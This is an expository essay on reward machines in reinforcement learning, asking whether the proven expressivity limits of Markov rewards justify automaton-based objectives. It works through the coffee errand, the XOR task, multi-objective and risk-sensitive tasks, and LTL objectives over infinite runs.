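# Do the expressivity limits of Markov reward justify reward machines and other automaton-based objectives?

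## Rewards that depend on history, and what a reward machine is

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the step. Over many attempts, the agent learns to make its total reward as large as possible. In the standard theory, the reward for a step depends only on that step. A reward machine is a small finite automaton that supplies the reward instead. It changes state as events happen, so it can reward the same step differently depending on what came before. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines in 2018. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) restated the definition more cleanly and added several learning methods built on it.

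### Markov decision processes

The usual model of the agent's environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ, which is above 0 and at most 1. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. If the agent earns rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on from some moment onward, its discounted return from that moment is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected return from every state. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if the agent earns it on the next step, but counts as about 0.59 if the agent earns it on the sixth. Discounting thus makes a reward worth more when the agent collects it early, as Alechina and Logan's *Introduction to Reinforcement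 Learning and Temporal Logic* explains.

"Markov" means that the present state screens off the past. The probabilities of what happens next depend on s and a, however the agent came to be in s, and so does the reward. Most of the theory rests on this. The value q\*(s, a) of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards satisfies the Bellman equation:

q\*(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ max q\*(s′, a′) ]

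Here the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. The equation involves only the current state and its successors, so a learning algorithm can keep one number for each pair of state and action and improve it from single steps of experience. A discounted process of this kind always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, meaning that it picks its action from the current state only. *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, by De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, starts from this standard result.

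### The coffee errand

Toro Icarte and colleagues explain their idea with an office gridworld, a grid of squares containing coffee stations, a mail room, an office, and decorations that break if the agent steps on them. The task is to fetch coffee and deliver it to the office without breaking anything. A simpler version is enough for the arithmetic. It has a corridor of six squares, numbered 0 to 5, with the office on square 0 and the coffee on square 5. A decoration stands in an alcove beside square 3. The agent starts on square 2 and picks up coffee by arriving on square 5.

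Suppose the state is only the agent's square. The step from square 1 to square 0 should earn a reward of 1 if the agent has already been to square 5, and 0 if it has not. No function r(s, a, s′) can do this, because s, a and s′ are the same in both cases. If the designer gives a reward of 1 for the step in both cases and ends the episode there, the agent will walk two squares left for a return of 0.9. Going to square 5 first takes eight steps and would return only 0.9⁷, about 0.48. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a similar failure in a robot that should make coffee only on request. Depending on how common requests are and how costly the coffee is, the robot may learn to make coffee always, or never, whatever the user wants.

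The errand needs a history-dependent reward (most of the literature writes "non-Markovian"), a function R(s₀, a₀, …, sₙ, aₙ, sₙ₊₁) of everything that has happened so far. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) point out in *LTL and Beyond* that an optimal policy for such a reward may no longer be memoryless and in general has to map histories to actions. In the corridor, for example, an agent on square 3 should go right before it has coffee and left afterwards, so it can't choose a direction from its square alone.

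Whether a reward is Markov, however, depends on what the state includes. If the state has one bit that records whether the agent has coffee, the reward for entering the office again depends only on the latest transition. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) fix a state space that suffices to describe the task, such as the (x, y) positions in a grid, and ask whether any reward function on that space can convey the task. A negative answer therefore applies only to that task with that state space. Enlarging the state nearly always makes a suitable Markov reward possible, and *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* describes the exceptions as pathological cases.

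Adding variables to the state by hand is easy when the reward depends on one past event, but harder when it depends on a long list of conditions. In planning research, the problem goes back to 1996, when *Rewarding Behaviors*, by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, considered an agent that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if a request came first, perhaps within a fixed number of steps. They remarked that finding a good set of extra variables takes "considerable cleverness", especially if the enlarged state space must stay small. They wrote the rewarded behaviour as a formula about the past and gave an algorithm that labels each state with the relevant part of the history. This produces an ordinary Markov decision process that standard methods can solve. Reward machines use the same approach, with an automaton in place of the labels.

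### The machine, formally

A reward machine needs a finite set P of propositions, each of which names an event that the agent can detect. For the errand, the propositions are *coffee*, *office* and *decoration*. The labelling function L : S × A × S → 2ᴾ maps each transition (s, a, s′) to the set of propositions that are true of it, where 2ᴾ is the set of all subsets of P. The step from square 4 to square 5 has the label {coffee}, the step from 1 to 0 has the label {office}, and a step between plain squares has the empty set as its label.

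Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the state where every episode starts. F is a set of terminal states, separate from U, which end the episode; it may be empty if the task never ends. The transition function δᵤ : U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F gives the next machine state from the current one and the label of the latest step. The reward function δᵣ : U × 2ᴾ → ℝ gives the agent's reward from the same two inputs. For the coffee errand, two states in U are enough, plus one terminal state for success and one for breakage.

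| Machine state | Label of the step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | neither coffee nor decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | broken (end) | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | neither office nor decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no decoration | delivered (end) | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | broken (end) | 0 |

In a successful episode, the agent walks right from square 2. The first two steps have empty labels, so the machine stays in u₀. The third step reaches square 5 and has the label {coffee}, so the machine moves to u₁, but the reward is still 0. The agent then takes four steps left, and the machine stays in u₁. The eighth step, from square 1 to square 0, has the label {office}. Because the machine is in u₁, the agent gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends.

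Now suppose the agent goes left first. Its second step is the same move from square 1 to square 0, with the same label {office}, but the machine is in u₀, where visiting the office gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. The agent then walks to square 5 and gets the coffee, which moves the machine to u₁. On the way back, it steps from square 3 into the alcove. The label is {decoration}, so the machine moves to its "broken" state and the episode ends with a return of 0, although the agent was three steps from delivering the coffee.

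Breaking a decoration gives a reward of 0 in this machine, so the agent loses only the delivery reward it could still have earned. An agent with no clean route to the office would have no reason to avoid the decorations. *Lecture 2* of Alechina and Logan's 2026 course instead sets the reward for stepping on a decoration to −∞. Its machine covers a longer errand, collecting coffee and mail in either order and then going to the office, and has six states: nothing collected, coffee only, mail only, both, delivered, and failed. The memory grows with the number of distinctions that matter to the reward, not with the length of the episode.

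In the more general version of the definition, δᵣ assigns each machine state a reward function over transitions (s, a, s′) instead of a number for each label. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a machine with a single state can express any Markov reward. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that reward machines cannot represent even Markov tasks without a suitable labelling function. Both claims are right because they concern different versions. Krug and Neider mean the simple version, in which the reward depends on the environment only through labels, so a proposition has to mark any square that should give a reward. In the general version, the reward can depend directly on the transition.

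Their wider complaint is that somebody has to write the labelling function for each environment and task, since standard reinforcement learning environments do not come with one. The reward machine also depends on that function being accurate. If the labelling function misses the agent picking up coffee, the machine stays in u₀ and the agent gets no reward for delivering it. A smaller restriction is that the machine's outputs are fixed numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a mining task in which the price of ore fluctuates, and extends the machines to output probability distributions over rewards.

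### Why the reward is Markov again

Run the environment and the machine side by side, and treat the pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state as the state. This is the product process. Its actions and discount factor are those of the original, and while the machine is in a working state u its transition probabilities are

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

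The environment's transitions are unchanged, and the machine state updates deterministically from the label. The reward for the step is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)), which is Markov over pairs because it depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair. The reward was history-dependent over squares because a square doesn't record earlier visits, but u records the one fact about the past that affects the reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy has the same expected discounted return in the product process as in the original environment with the machine attached, so the translation doesn't change the task.

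In the corridor, the best action on square 2 depends on the machine state. In u₀, going right leads to a delivery in eight steps and is worth 0.9⁷, about 0.48, while going left first adds two steps and is worth about 0.39. In u₁, the office is two steps away, so going left is worth 0.9 and going right about 0.73. A policy π(a | s, u) that sees both the square and the machine state can therefore be memoryless and still optimal. De Giacomo and colleagues note that, in general, every policy for the product corresponds to a history-dependent policy for the original process, and vice versa.

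The construction requires that the agent can see the machine state or work it out, and it multiplies the size of the state space by the number of machine states. This growth is trivial for the errand, where seven squares and two working states make fourteen pairs, and for Krug and Neider's office grid of 15 by 11 squares, where 165 states become 330. It is less trivial with a large machine. Any standard learning algorithm can run on the product without changes, and algorithms that use the machine's structure can do better.

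### Writing the task as a formula

A designer need not draw the automaton by hand. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about sequences of events, which computer scientists first devised to specify concurrent programs. It adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not": X φ means that φ holds at the next step, F φ that it holds eventually, G φ that it holds always, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ does. The original logic concerns infinite sequences, which bring difficulties of their own. Episodes end, so much of the work on reward machines uses the finite-trace version, LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, analysed in 2013. In that notation Camacho and colleagues' formula for the coffee errand is essentially

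G ¬decoration ∧ F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G(coffee → G(office ↔ final)),

where *final* is true only at the last step of the sequence. The first part forbids breakages and the second asks for coffee and, later, the office. The third looks odd. It requires that after the coffee the agent be at the office at the last step and at no step before, and its purpose is to stop the agent from earning the reward a second time by lingering there.

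For every LTLf formula there is a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the sequences of labels that satisfy it. Camacho and colleagues turn this automaton into a reward machine by giving the chosen reward on each transition into an accepting state and 0 on all others. For the formula above, with a reward of 1, this gives the machine in the table. When there are several formulas with separate rewards, they run the automata in parallel and add the rewards. Software for the translation exists and works well in practice, but in the worst case the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and the product process grows with it. Not every automaton can be translated back into an LTLf formula. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of having even length, a property that a two-state automaton can check but no LTLf formula can express.

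### Two open questions

The coffee errand requires one bit of memory. A designer can add the bit to the state by hand, a reward machine can supply it, or the agent can store it in its own memory. Because there are alternatives to the reward machine, the purpose of the automaton is less clear than it first seems.

One argument for reward machines is expressive power. Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward on the given state space can capture certain tasks, and a reward machine can reward behavior that such a reward cannot. But the machine does this by enlarging the state, which makes the reward Markov, and a designer could enlarge the state without an automaton. Advocates of these methods often give other reasons first. Toro Icarte and colleagues begin with sample efficiency, the hope that an agent with access to the structure of its reward will learn from fewer interactions, and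 mention expressive power last. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, recommend logical specifications as more intuitive and precise than hand-designed rewards. This leaves open whether expressive power or one of these other benefits justifies the automaton.

Leaving memory to the agent has become a more natural alternative as recurrent networks, which carry a learned summary of the past from step to step, have become common in agents. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) contrasts the two approaches. Adding a perfect machine state to the agent's observations makes the environment Markov, and without it the network must learn what to retain. That may be hard in the errand, because arriving at the coffee brings no reward and so there is no immediate signal that the event should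 be remembered. If a network can learn to remember it anyway, does an agent with its own memory still need a reward machine?

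## Tasks no Markov reward expresses, and which of them a reward machine does

Reward machines can express every task that Markov rewards can, so how much they add depends on which tasks Markov rewards miss. Abel and colleagues proved that such tasks exist under three different definitions of "task", and later papers have found whole families of them. Some of these tasks need a reward that depends on an earlier step, and a small automaton is enough to express them. Others are inexpressible for reasons unrelated to memory, and no reward machine of any size can express them.

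### Three definitions of a task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only through rewards. The environment is a finite Markov decision process with a fixed start state s₀ and no reward function. Alice could define the task as the one policy that Bob should learn, but in a gridworld with a goal square and a fire, for example, Bob couldn't tell from this whether walking into the fire is worse than staying at the start.

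Their three definitions let Alice say more. With a *set of acceptable policies*, she sorts the deterministic memoryless policies into good and bad. With an *ordering of policies*, she says which policy in some or all pairs is better, or that the two are equally good. With an *ordering of trajectories*, she compares sequences of N states and actions in the same way. She could use this to tell Bob, for example, to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or else get to a subgoal within twenty.

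A reward function *realises* the task if the values it produces agree exactly with what Alice specified. A policy's value is its expected discounted return from s₀, and a trajectory's value is its discounted return over the N steps. To realise a set of acceptable policies, a reward must give every acceptable policy the same optimal value and every unacceptable one a lower value. In a looser "range" version, acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Whether a reward realises the task doesn't depend on how quickly Bob learns from it.

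The theorem is that, for each of the three definitions, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward realises. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a task is a single deterministic memoryless policy, a Markov reward always exists. A reward of 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other makes that policy the only one that is best from every state. They still prefer to define tasks as orderings, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

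### The XOR task

The simplest counterexample has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The agent starts in s₀, and both actions take it to s₁. From s₁, both actions again lead to the same state, and which state that is does not affect the argument. Write πᵢⱼ for the policy that takes aᵢ in s₀ and aⱼ in s₁. Alice accepts π₁₂ and π₂₁, which choose different actions in the two states, and rejects π₁₁ and π₂₂. The task is named after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

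Since the actions don't affect where the agent goes, all four policies visit the states equally often. Let d₀ and d₁ be the discounted numbers of visits. If s₁ leads back to s₀ and γ = 0.9, for example, d₀ is about 5.26 and d₁ about 4.74. The value of a policy is then

V(πᵢⱼ) = d₀ r(s₀, aᵢ) + d₁ r(s₁, aⱼ).

One term depends only on the choice in s₀ and the other only on the choice in s₁. Adding up the values of the two bad policies gives the same four terms as adding up the values of the two good ones:

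V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂) = V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁).

Suppose that both good policies are optimal, with value V\*. The right-hand side is then 2V\*. Neither bad policy can have a value above V\*, so the left-hand side equals 2V\* only if both bad policies also have value V\*. Any Markov reward that makes the two good policies optimal therefore makes all four optimal. No Markov reward expresses the looser range version either, because if each good policy had a higher value than both bad ones, the right-hand side would be larger than the left.

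Abel and colleagues add that changing the transitions does not let a Markov reward express the task. Suppose again that π₁₂ and π₂₁ are both optimal from s₀, so that both actions are optimal there. If a₁ can lead from s₀ to s₁, then a₂, which π₁₂ takes in s₁, is optimal in s₁, so the bad policy π₂₂ is optimal too. If a₁ cannot lead to s₁, the bad policy π₁₁ behaves identically to π₁₂ from s₀ and has the same value.

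A more natural task with the same problem is "always move in the same direction" in a grid whose states are (x, y) positions. Its four good policies are always up, always down, always left and always right. Skalse and Abate explain that any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must itself be optimal, so a policy that goes up on some squares and left on others would tie with the good ones. The looser version also fails, because one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. Every policy on the way from a good policy to an optimal one must therefore be good. But the four good policies differ on every square, so changing the action on one square gives a bad policy.

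The coffee errand fails for the same reason if Alice states it as an ordering of trajectories. Take trajectories of eight steps in the corridor. In the first six, the agent either fetches the coffee and returns to square 2, or dithers between squares 2 and 3. In the last two, it either walks left to the office or steps right and back. Alice wants fetching the coffee and then visiting the office to come out on top. The other three combinations should tie, since an incomplete errand is worth nothing. The second part always begins on square 2, so a Markov return is a sum of one amount for the first part and another for the second:

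G(fetch, office) + G(dither, wait) = G(fetch, wait) + G(dither, office).

If three of these returns are equal, so is the fourth. A Markov reward can give the delivery a higher return than the other three, but only if it also rewards getting coffee without delivering it and visiting the office without coffee.

### A test, and how often tasks fail it

Alice can use an algorithm from Abel and colleagues instead of looking for such equations by hand. It either finds a Markov reward that realises the task or reports that none exists. For each policy, it computes the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take each action in each state. The policy's value is the sum of these numbers multiplied by the rewards, so each of Alice's requirements becomes a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program then maximises the margin ε between good and bad policies subject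 to these constraints. In the XOR task, the constraints are V(π₁₂) = V(π₂₁), V(π₁₁) + ε ≤ V(π₁₂) and V(π₂₂) + ε ≤ V(π₁₂). Adding the two inequalities and using the equation for the sums gives 2ε ≤ 0, so no positive margin exists.

For a set of acceptable policies, the program need only compare the good policies with their "fringe", the bad policies that differ from a good one in a single state, because any path of improvements from a bad policy to an optimal one must cross the fringe. The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of the task, but the task itself can be very large, since an environment with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| deterministic policies. The algorithm also needs to be free to choose any real numbers as rewards. If Alice may use only a fixed, finite list of reward values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard. *On the Expressivity of Markov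 Reward (Extended Abstract)* (2022), a shorter paper by the same researchers, suggests using the algorithm to detect when the chosen state representation may be insufficient for the task.

They also used it to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. The environments were small, usually with four states and three actions, which allows 81 deterministic policies. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many had a Markov reward. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward. More sets had one under the range version, and fewer had one as the acceptable policies became less alike. One would expect that last trend from the argument about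 changing one state at a time.

The experiment shows that the counterexamples are not isolated cases. It gives little evidence of how often a designer will run into one, because nobody chose these sets of policies for a purpose, and Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to their environments. When a Markov reward exists, it can work well. In the gridworld with the fire, where the agent slips with probability 0.35, Abel and colleagues derived a reward from a set of two very cautious policies. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, found one of the two faster with this reward than with the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. This is not surprising, since the set already contains a lot of information about how to behave.

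### What a little memory repairs

A reward machine for the XOR task needs three non-terminal states. It starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ or u₂ according to whether the agent takes a₁ or a₂ in s₀. On the next step it gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action differs from the one it took in s₀ and 0 if it is the same, and then ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the two good policies each have value 0.9 and the two bad ones have value 0. The two sums are no longer equal, because the reward in s₁ now depends on what the agent did in s₀.

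Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar machine for an environment in which every action swaps the two states and the start is random. Their machine runs forever, recording the latest action and giving a reward of 1 whenever the next one is different. A good policy gets 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a discounted return of 9 at γ = 0.9, while a bad policy's return is 0.

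"Always move in the same direction" needs one machine state for the start, one for each direction, and a terminal state. The machine records the direction the agent first chooses and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent keeps to it. If the agent chooses another direction, the machine gives −1 and ends the episode. An agent that goes up from a fixed start and never slips visits only the start and the squares above it. A policy that goes up on those squares and left everywhere else therefore behaves exactly like "always up" and gets the same reward. For the four intended policies to be the only optimal ones, slips must be able to carry the agent to every square, whatever its policy. Otherwise, the optimal policies are those that keep to one direction on the squares they visit, which is probably all the designer wanted.

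A reward machine can express any ordering of trajectories with a fixed length, provided its labels distinguish every state and action. It can keep a separate state for every possible beginning of a trajectory and give whatever reward the ordering requires on the last step. Such a machine can become large. Counting only moves left and right, the eight-step trajectories in the corridor have 255 beginnings, from the empty one to those of seven steps, whereas the coffee machine has two working states. Abel and colleagues give this kind of growth as a reason for not studying general history-dependent rewards.

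The same construction applies to policy tasks in any deterministic environment with a fixed start, where each deterministic memoryless policy produces a single trajectory. If two trajectories differ, they differ within the first |S| steps, because by then the agent has visited every state it will ever visit. A machine that stores those steps can give each trajectory any value, so the only policy tasks it can't express are those that distinguish between policies with the same trajectory.

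### Where memory does not help

Abel and colleagues' other two-state example is a task of this kind. The agent never leaves s₀. Alice accepts only π₂₁ and rejects π₂₂, although both take a₂ in s₀ and differ only in s₁. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which discusses both examples, explains that no Markov reward can separate the two policies because neither ever reaches s₁. A reward machine can't separate them either, because it computes rewards from what happens, and the same things happen under both policies. This is still true if the policy can see the machine state.

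This loss does not seem serious, because nobody watching the agent could tell the two policies apart. Abel and colleagues also note that one set of axioms for rational preferences, proposed by Silviu Pitis in 2019, explicitly rules out preferences between such policies. The difference would matter if Alice expected the environment to change so that the agent could reach s₁, but she could then describe the task in an environment where the agent can already reach it.

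Reward machines also fail on a small variation of the XOR task. Suppose that a coin flip puts the agent in s₀ or s₁, where it stays for the whole episode, and Alice still wants different actions in the two states. The value of a policy under any reward machine is now ½f(s₀, aᵢ) + ½f(s₁, aⱼ), where f is the return from an episode spent in one state taking one action. This has the same form as the Markov value, so the values of the two acceptable policies again have the same sum as those of the two unacceptable ones. The machine can record everything that happens in an episode, but no episode contains both choices. This failure is more troublesome than the one involving the unreachable state because an observer who watched enough episodes would see the behavior Alice cares about.

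### Several objectives, risk, and what is possible

Skalse and Abate study three families of tasks that are closer to what designers want. They define a task as an ordering of all policies, including ones that choose actions at random.

In a multi-objective task, the agent has several reward functions, and a rule combines its expected returns into one ordering of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce this ordering only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of the returns. This excludes MaxMin, which ranks policies by their lowest expected return. It also excludes maximizing one return while keeping another above a threshold, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and comparing policies on the returns in strict order of priority. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a MaxMin problem in which the same return is always the lowest.

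Whether memory helps depends on the environment. Suppose the agent acts only once, with a₁ giving one unit of the first reward and a₂ giving one unit of the second. A policy that takes a₁ with probability p has expected returns of p and 1 − p, so MaxMin ranks p = ½ highest. A reward machine can only assign some reward x to a₁ and y to a₂. The policy's value is then px + (1 − p)y, which is linear in p and so can't have a unique maximum at p = ½. But if the agent faces the same choice repeatedly, a machine can give a reward of 1 when the agent's second action differs from its first. A memoryless policy then has an expected return of 2γp(1 − p), which ranks such policies just as MaxMin does. This is a special case, and it works because the agent repeats the choice within an episode.

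A designer may instead care about the smaller of the two totals in each episode, averaged over episodes. A reward machine suits this objective better, because it can track both totals, provided they take only finitely many values, and give a reward based on the smaller one at the end of the episode.

Risk-sensitive tasks show the role of the running total more clearly. Economists usually model risk aversion with a concave utility function, under which each extra unit adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a return equal to such a function of the original return. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, their returns differ only by a positive factor and a constant, which rules out exponential, logarithmic and quadratic utilities.

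Suppose the agent plays two rounds. In each it can take 5 for certain or gamble on an even chance of 11, and its utility is the square root of the total, ignoring discounting. If it enters the last round with nothing, the certain 5 adds 2.24 to its utility and the gamble adds 1.66 on average. If it enters with 11, the gamble is slightly better, adding 0.687 on average against 0.683 for the certain 5. If the state doesn't record the winnings, a Markov reward must give the same rewards in both situations. A reward machine with states for totals of 0, 5 and 11 can give the exact increase in utility each time.

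A finite machine can do this whenever the total takes finitely many values, as it does if episodes have a maximum length. If episodes never end and rewards are discounted, the total can take infinitely many values, each of which changes how much the next reward adds to the utility, so the machine can only approximate the utility. Skalse and Abate mention that even a Markov reward is enough in a tree-shaped environment, because the agent can reach each state in only one way and the state therefore determines the past.

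The last family is what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction that the agent should always be *able* to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. One reason to want this is that a simulation may underestimate some dangers, so an agent that avoids risky states is safer than one that avoids only unsafe ones. In any one known environment, the designer can construct a Markov reward for the task by working out which states allow a return and penalizing the rest. But except in trivial cases, no single Markov reward works in all environments, because which states allow a return depends on the transitions.

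A reward machine doesn't help here, because a record of everything the agent did still doesn't show what it could have done. Skalse and Abate rule out linear temporal logic for the same reason, since it can describe only what actually occurs. The designer could supply a labelling function with the proposition "return is possible", but a Markov reward could use the same information. Skalse and Abate suggest, but do not test, a remedy in which the agent learns how well it could perform the return task from each state and feeds that estimate into the reward.

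### Seventeen formalisms compared

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, including reward machines. For each ordered pair, they ask whether the first can produce every ordering of policies that the second can, in every finite environment. Like Skalse and Abate, they consider memoryless policies that may choose actions at random. Their reward machines read raw transitions, so a poor labelling function can't limit what the machines express.

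Reward machines are strictly more expressive than Markov rewards, as the XOR task proves. But Markov reward is the only one of the 16 other formalisms that they fully cover. Eleven can express everything a reward machine can and more. Each of the remaining four can express something that a reward machine can't, and vice versa. Two of these, linear temporal logic and long-run average reward, have this advantage because they can rank policies discontinuously over infinite time.

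The other two depend on features of a policy that don't belong to any single trajectory. Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term for the policy's action probabilities, for example to encourage randomness. "Outer nonlinear" Markov reward applies a function to the expected return. Subramani and colleagues show that this can also express XOR, without memory. Each step gives a reward of 1 or −1, chosen so that the two rewards cancel under the bad policies but have the same sign under the good ones. Taking the absolute value of the expected return then ranks the good policies above the bad ones. XOR alone is therefore not an argument for an automaton. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) uses the same task to motivate rewards with several components.

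A function applied to the expected return can also express a goal that reward machines can't, which is to reach an outcome with probability at least one half, with no credit for a higher probability. Suppose the agent acts once, and its policy reaches the outcome with probability p. If a machine gives reward x for the outcome and y otherwise, the policy's value is px + (1 − p)y. All policies with p between ½ and 1 must have the same value, so x = y. But then every policy has the same value, including one that never reaches the outcome. Adding machine states would not help, because the reward in each episode can depend on whether the outcome occurred but not on how likely it was.

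Whether designers should want such a goal is debatable. Subramani and colleagues relate the question to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for preferences over lotteries. In an environment with finitely many possible trajectories, if an ordering of lotteries over trajectories satisfies the axioms, each trajectory can be given a numerical score so that better lotteries have higher expected scores. The threshold goal violates the independence axiom. It ranks certain success and a ½ chance of success equally, but if something unrelated halves both probabilities, it ranks ½ above ¼. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that someone who accepts the axioms may see little reason to go beyond scores for trajectories. Still, rules such as "succeed at least half the time" are easy to find in real requirements, and a designer who means one literally needs something other than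 a reward machine.

### When the policy can see the machine state

Abel and colleagues compare deterministic memoryless policies, and Subramani and colleagues also include stochastic ones. An agent trained with a reward machine normally sees the machine state as well, so its policy can depend on the past. The difference matters more for the coffee errand than for XOR, because no deterministic policy that sees only the square can deliver the coffee, so a set of such policies can't describe the errand.

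A formalism that cannot express a task over memoryless policies still cannot express it when Alice also compares policies with memory. A formalism that can express a task over memoryless policies may not be able to once policies with memory are included, as Subramani and colleagues explain, and their table for policies with memory has many blank cells. In one respect, including these policies increases the advantage of reward machines over Markov rewards. In the two-state environment, suppose one policy flips a coin in each state, while a second flips a coin in s₀ and then takes the action it did not choose there when it is in s₁. Both take each action equally often in each state, so every Markov reward gives them the same value. The XOR machine gives the first policy 0.45 and the second 0.9.

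A reward machine that expresses a task for memoryless policies can also fail to express it once policies can depend on the machine state. Skalse and Abate give "play rock, paper, and scissors with equal probability" as a task for which no Markov reward makes the desired policy uniquely optimal. If the agent plays many rounds, a machine can give a reward of 1 when the first three moves are all different. The best memoryless policy then plays each move with probability ⅓ and gets the reward with probability 2/9. But a policy that depends on the machine state can get the reward every time by playing rock, then paper, then scissors, and the designer wanted to avoid such predictable play.

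The machine for MaxMin fails in a similar way. With γ = 0.9, a policy that alternates between the two actions has an expected return of 5.26 in one reward and 4.74 in the other. A policy that flips a coin once and then repeats the same action forever has an expected return of 5 in each, so it scores higher under MaxMin, but the machine gives it no reward. Both machines worked only because the agent could not react to them.

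### How much of the shortfall a reward machine removes

| Task | Does a reward machine express it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| XOR in one episode | Yes | It can record the earlier action |
| Always move in the same direction | Yes, as far as the squares the agent visits | It can record the first direction |
| Orderings of trajectories of fixed length | Yes, but the machine may be very large | It can store the whole trajectory |
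| Policies that differ only in unreachable states | No | They produce the same trajectories |
| XOR across separate episodes | No | No episode contains both choices |
| Nonlinear rules for several expected returns | Only in special cases | The rule applies to averages over episodes |
| Risk-averse utility of the total reward | Yes if the total takes finitely many values, otherwise approximately | It can record the total |
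| Staying able to return, in any environment | No | Trajectories don't show what was possible |
| An outcome with probability at least ½, no credit beyond | No | Probability is not an event in an episode |

A reward machine overcomes the limits of Markov reward that come from forgetting earlier events in the same episode, as long as a finite record of those events is enough. It can express the XOR example that Abel and colleagues use in their proof for all three definitions of a task, which leaves only their example with the unreachable state. It helps much less with the tasks that Skalse and Abate prove inexpressible. Bounded risk-averse tasks become expressible, but most multi-objective tasks do not, and no modal tasks do. A designer who cites the impossibility results in favor of a reward machine therefore has to show that the task depends on the history of an episode, rather than on averages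 across episodes or on what the agent could have done.

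## Temporal logic over unbounded time

The coffee errand ends when the agent delivers the coffee or breaks something, so its formula only needs to describe a finite sequence of steps. Other tasks have no last step, such as a patrol robot that should keep returning to every room, or a safety rule that should hold for as long as the machine runs. The original version of LTL, which is defined over infinite runs, can state such tasks directly. It also replaces the discounted sum with a different way of scoring policies, and that change matters for the expressivity argument at least as much as the automaton does.

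### Scoring a whole run

An LTL objective scores a policy by the probability that its run satisfies a formula φ:

J(π) = P(the infinite run satisfies φ when the agent follows π).

Under an LTL objective, each run either succeeds or fails, and there is no discount factor, so reaching a goal on the millionth step counts as much as reaching it on the third. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write three standard control tasks as LTL formulas in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, using G for "always" and F for "eventually". Balancing a pole on a cart is G *up*, driving a car up a hill is F *goal*, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is F G *up*. With the operators in the other order, G F *room* means that the robot visits the room infinitely often.

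A finite automaton accepts or rejects a finite sequence according to the state in which it stops. On an infinite run it never stops, so acceptance has to depend on the states it keeps returning to. A Büchi automaton has a set of marked states and accepts a run that visits at least one of them infinitely often. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs, each with a set of good states and a set of bad states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits some good state infinitely often and every bad state only finitely often. An objective is omega-regular if a deterministic Rabin automaton accepts exactly the desired sequences of labels. Every LTL formula defines an omega-regular objective, and so do some conditions that LTL cannot express, such as "p holds at every second step, whatever happens in between".

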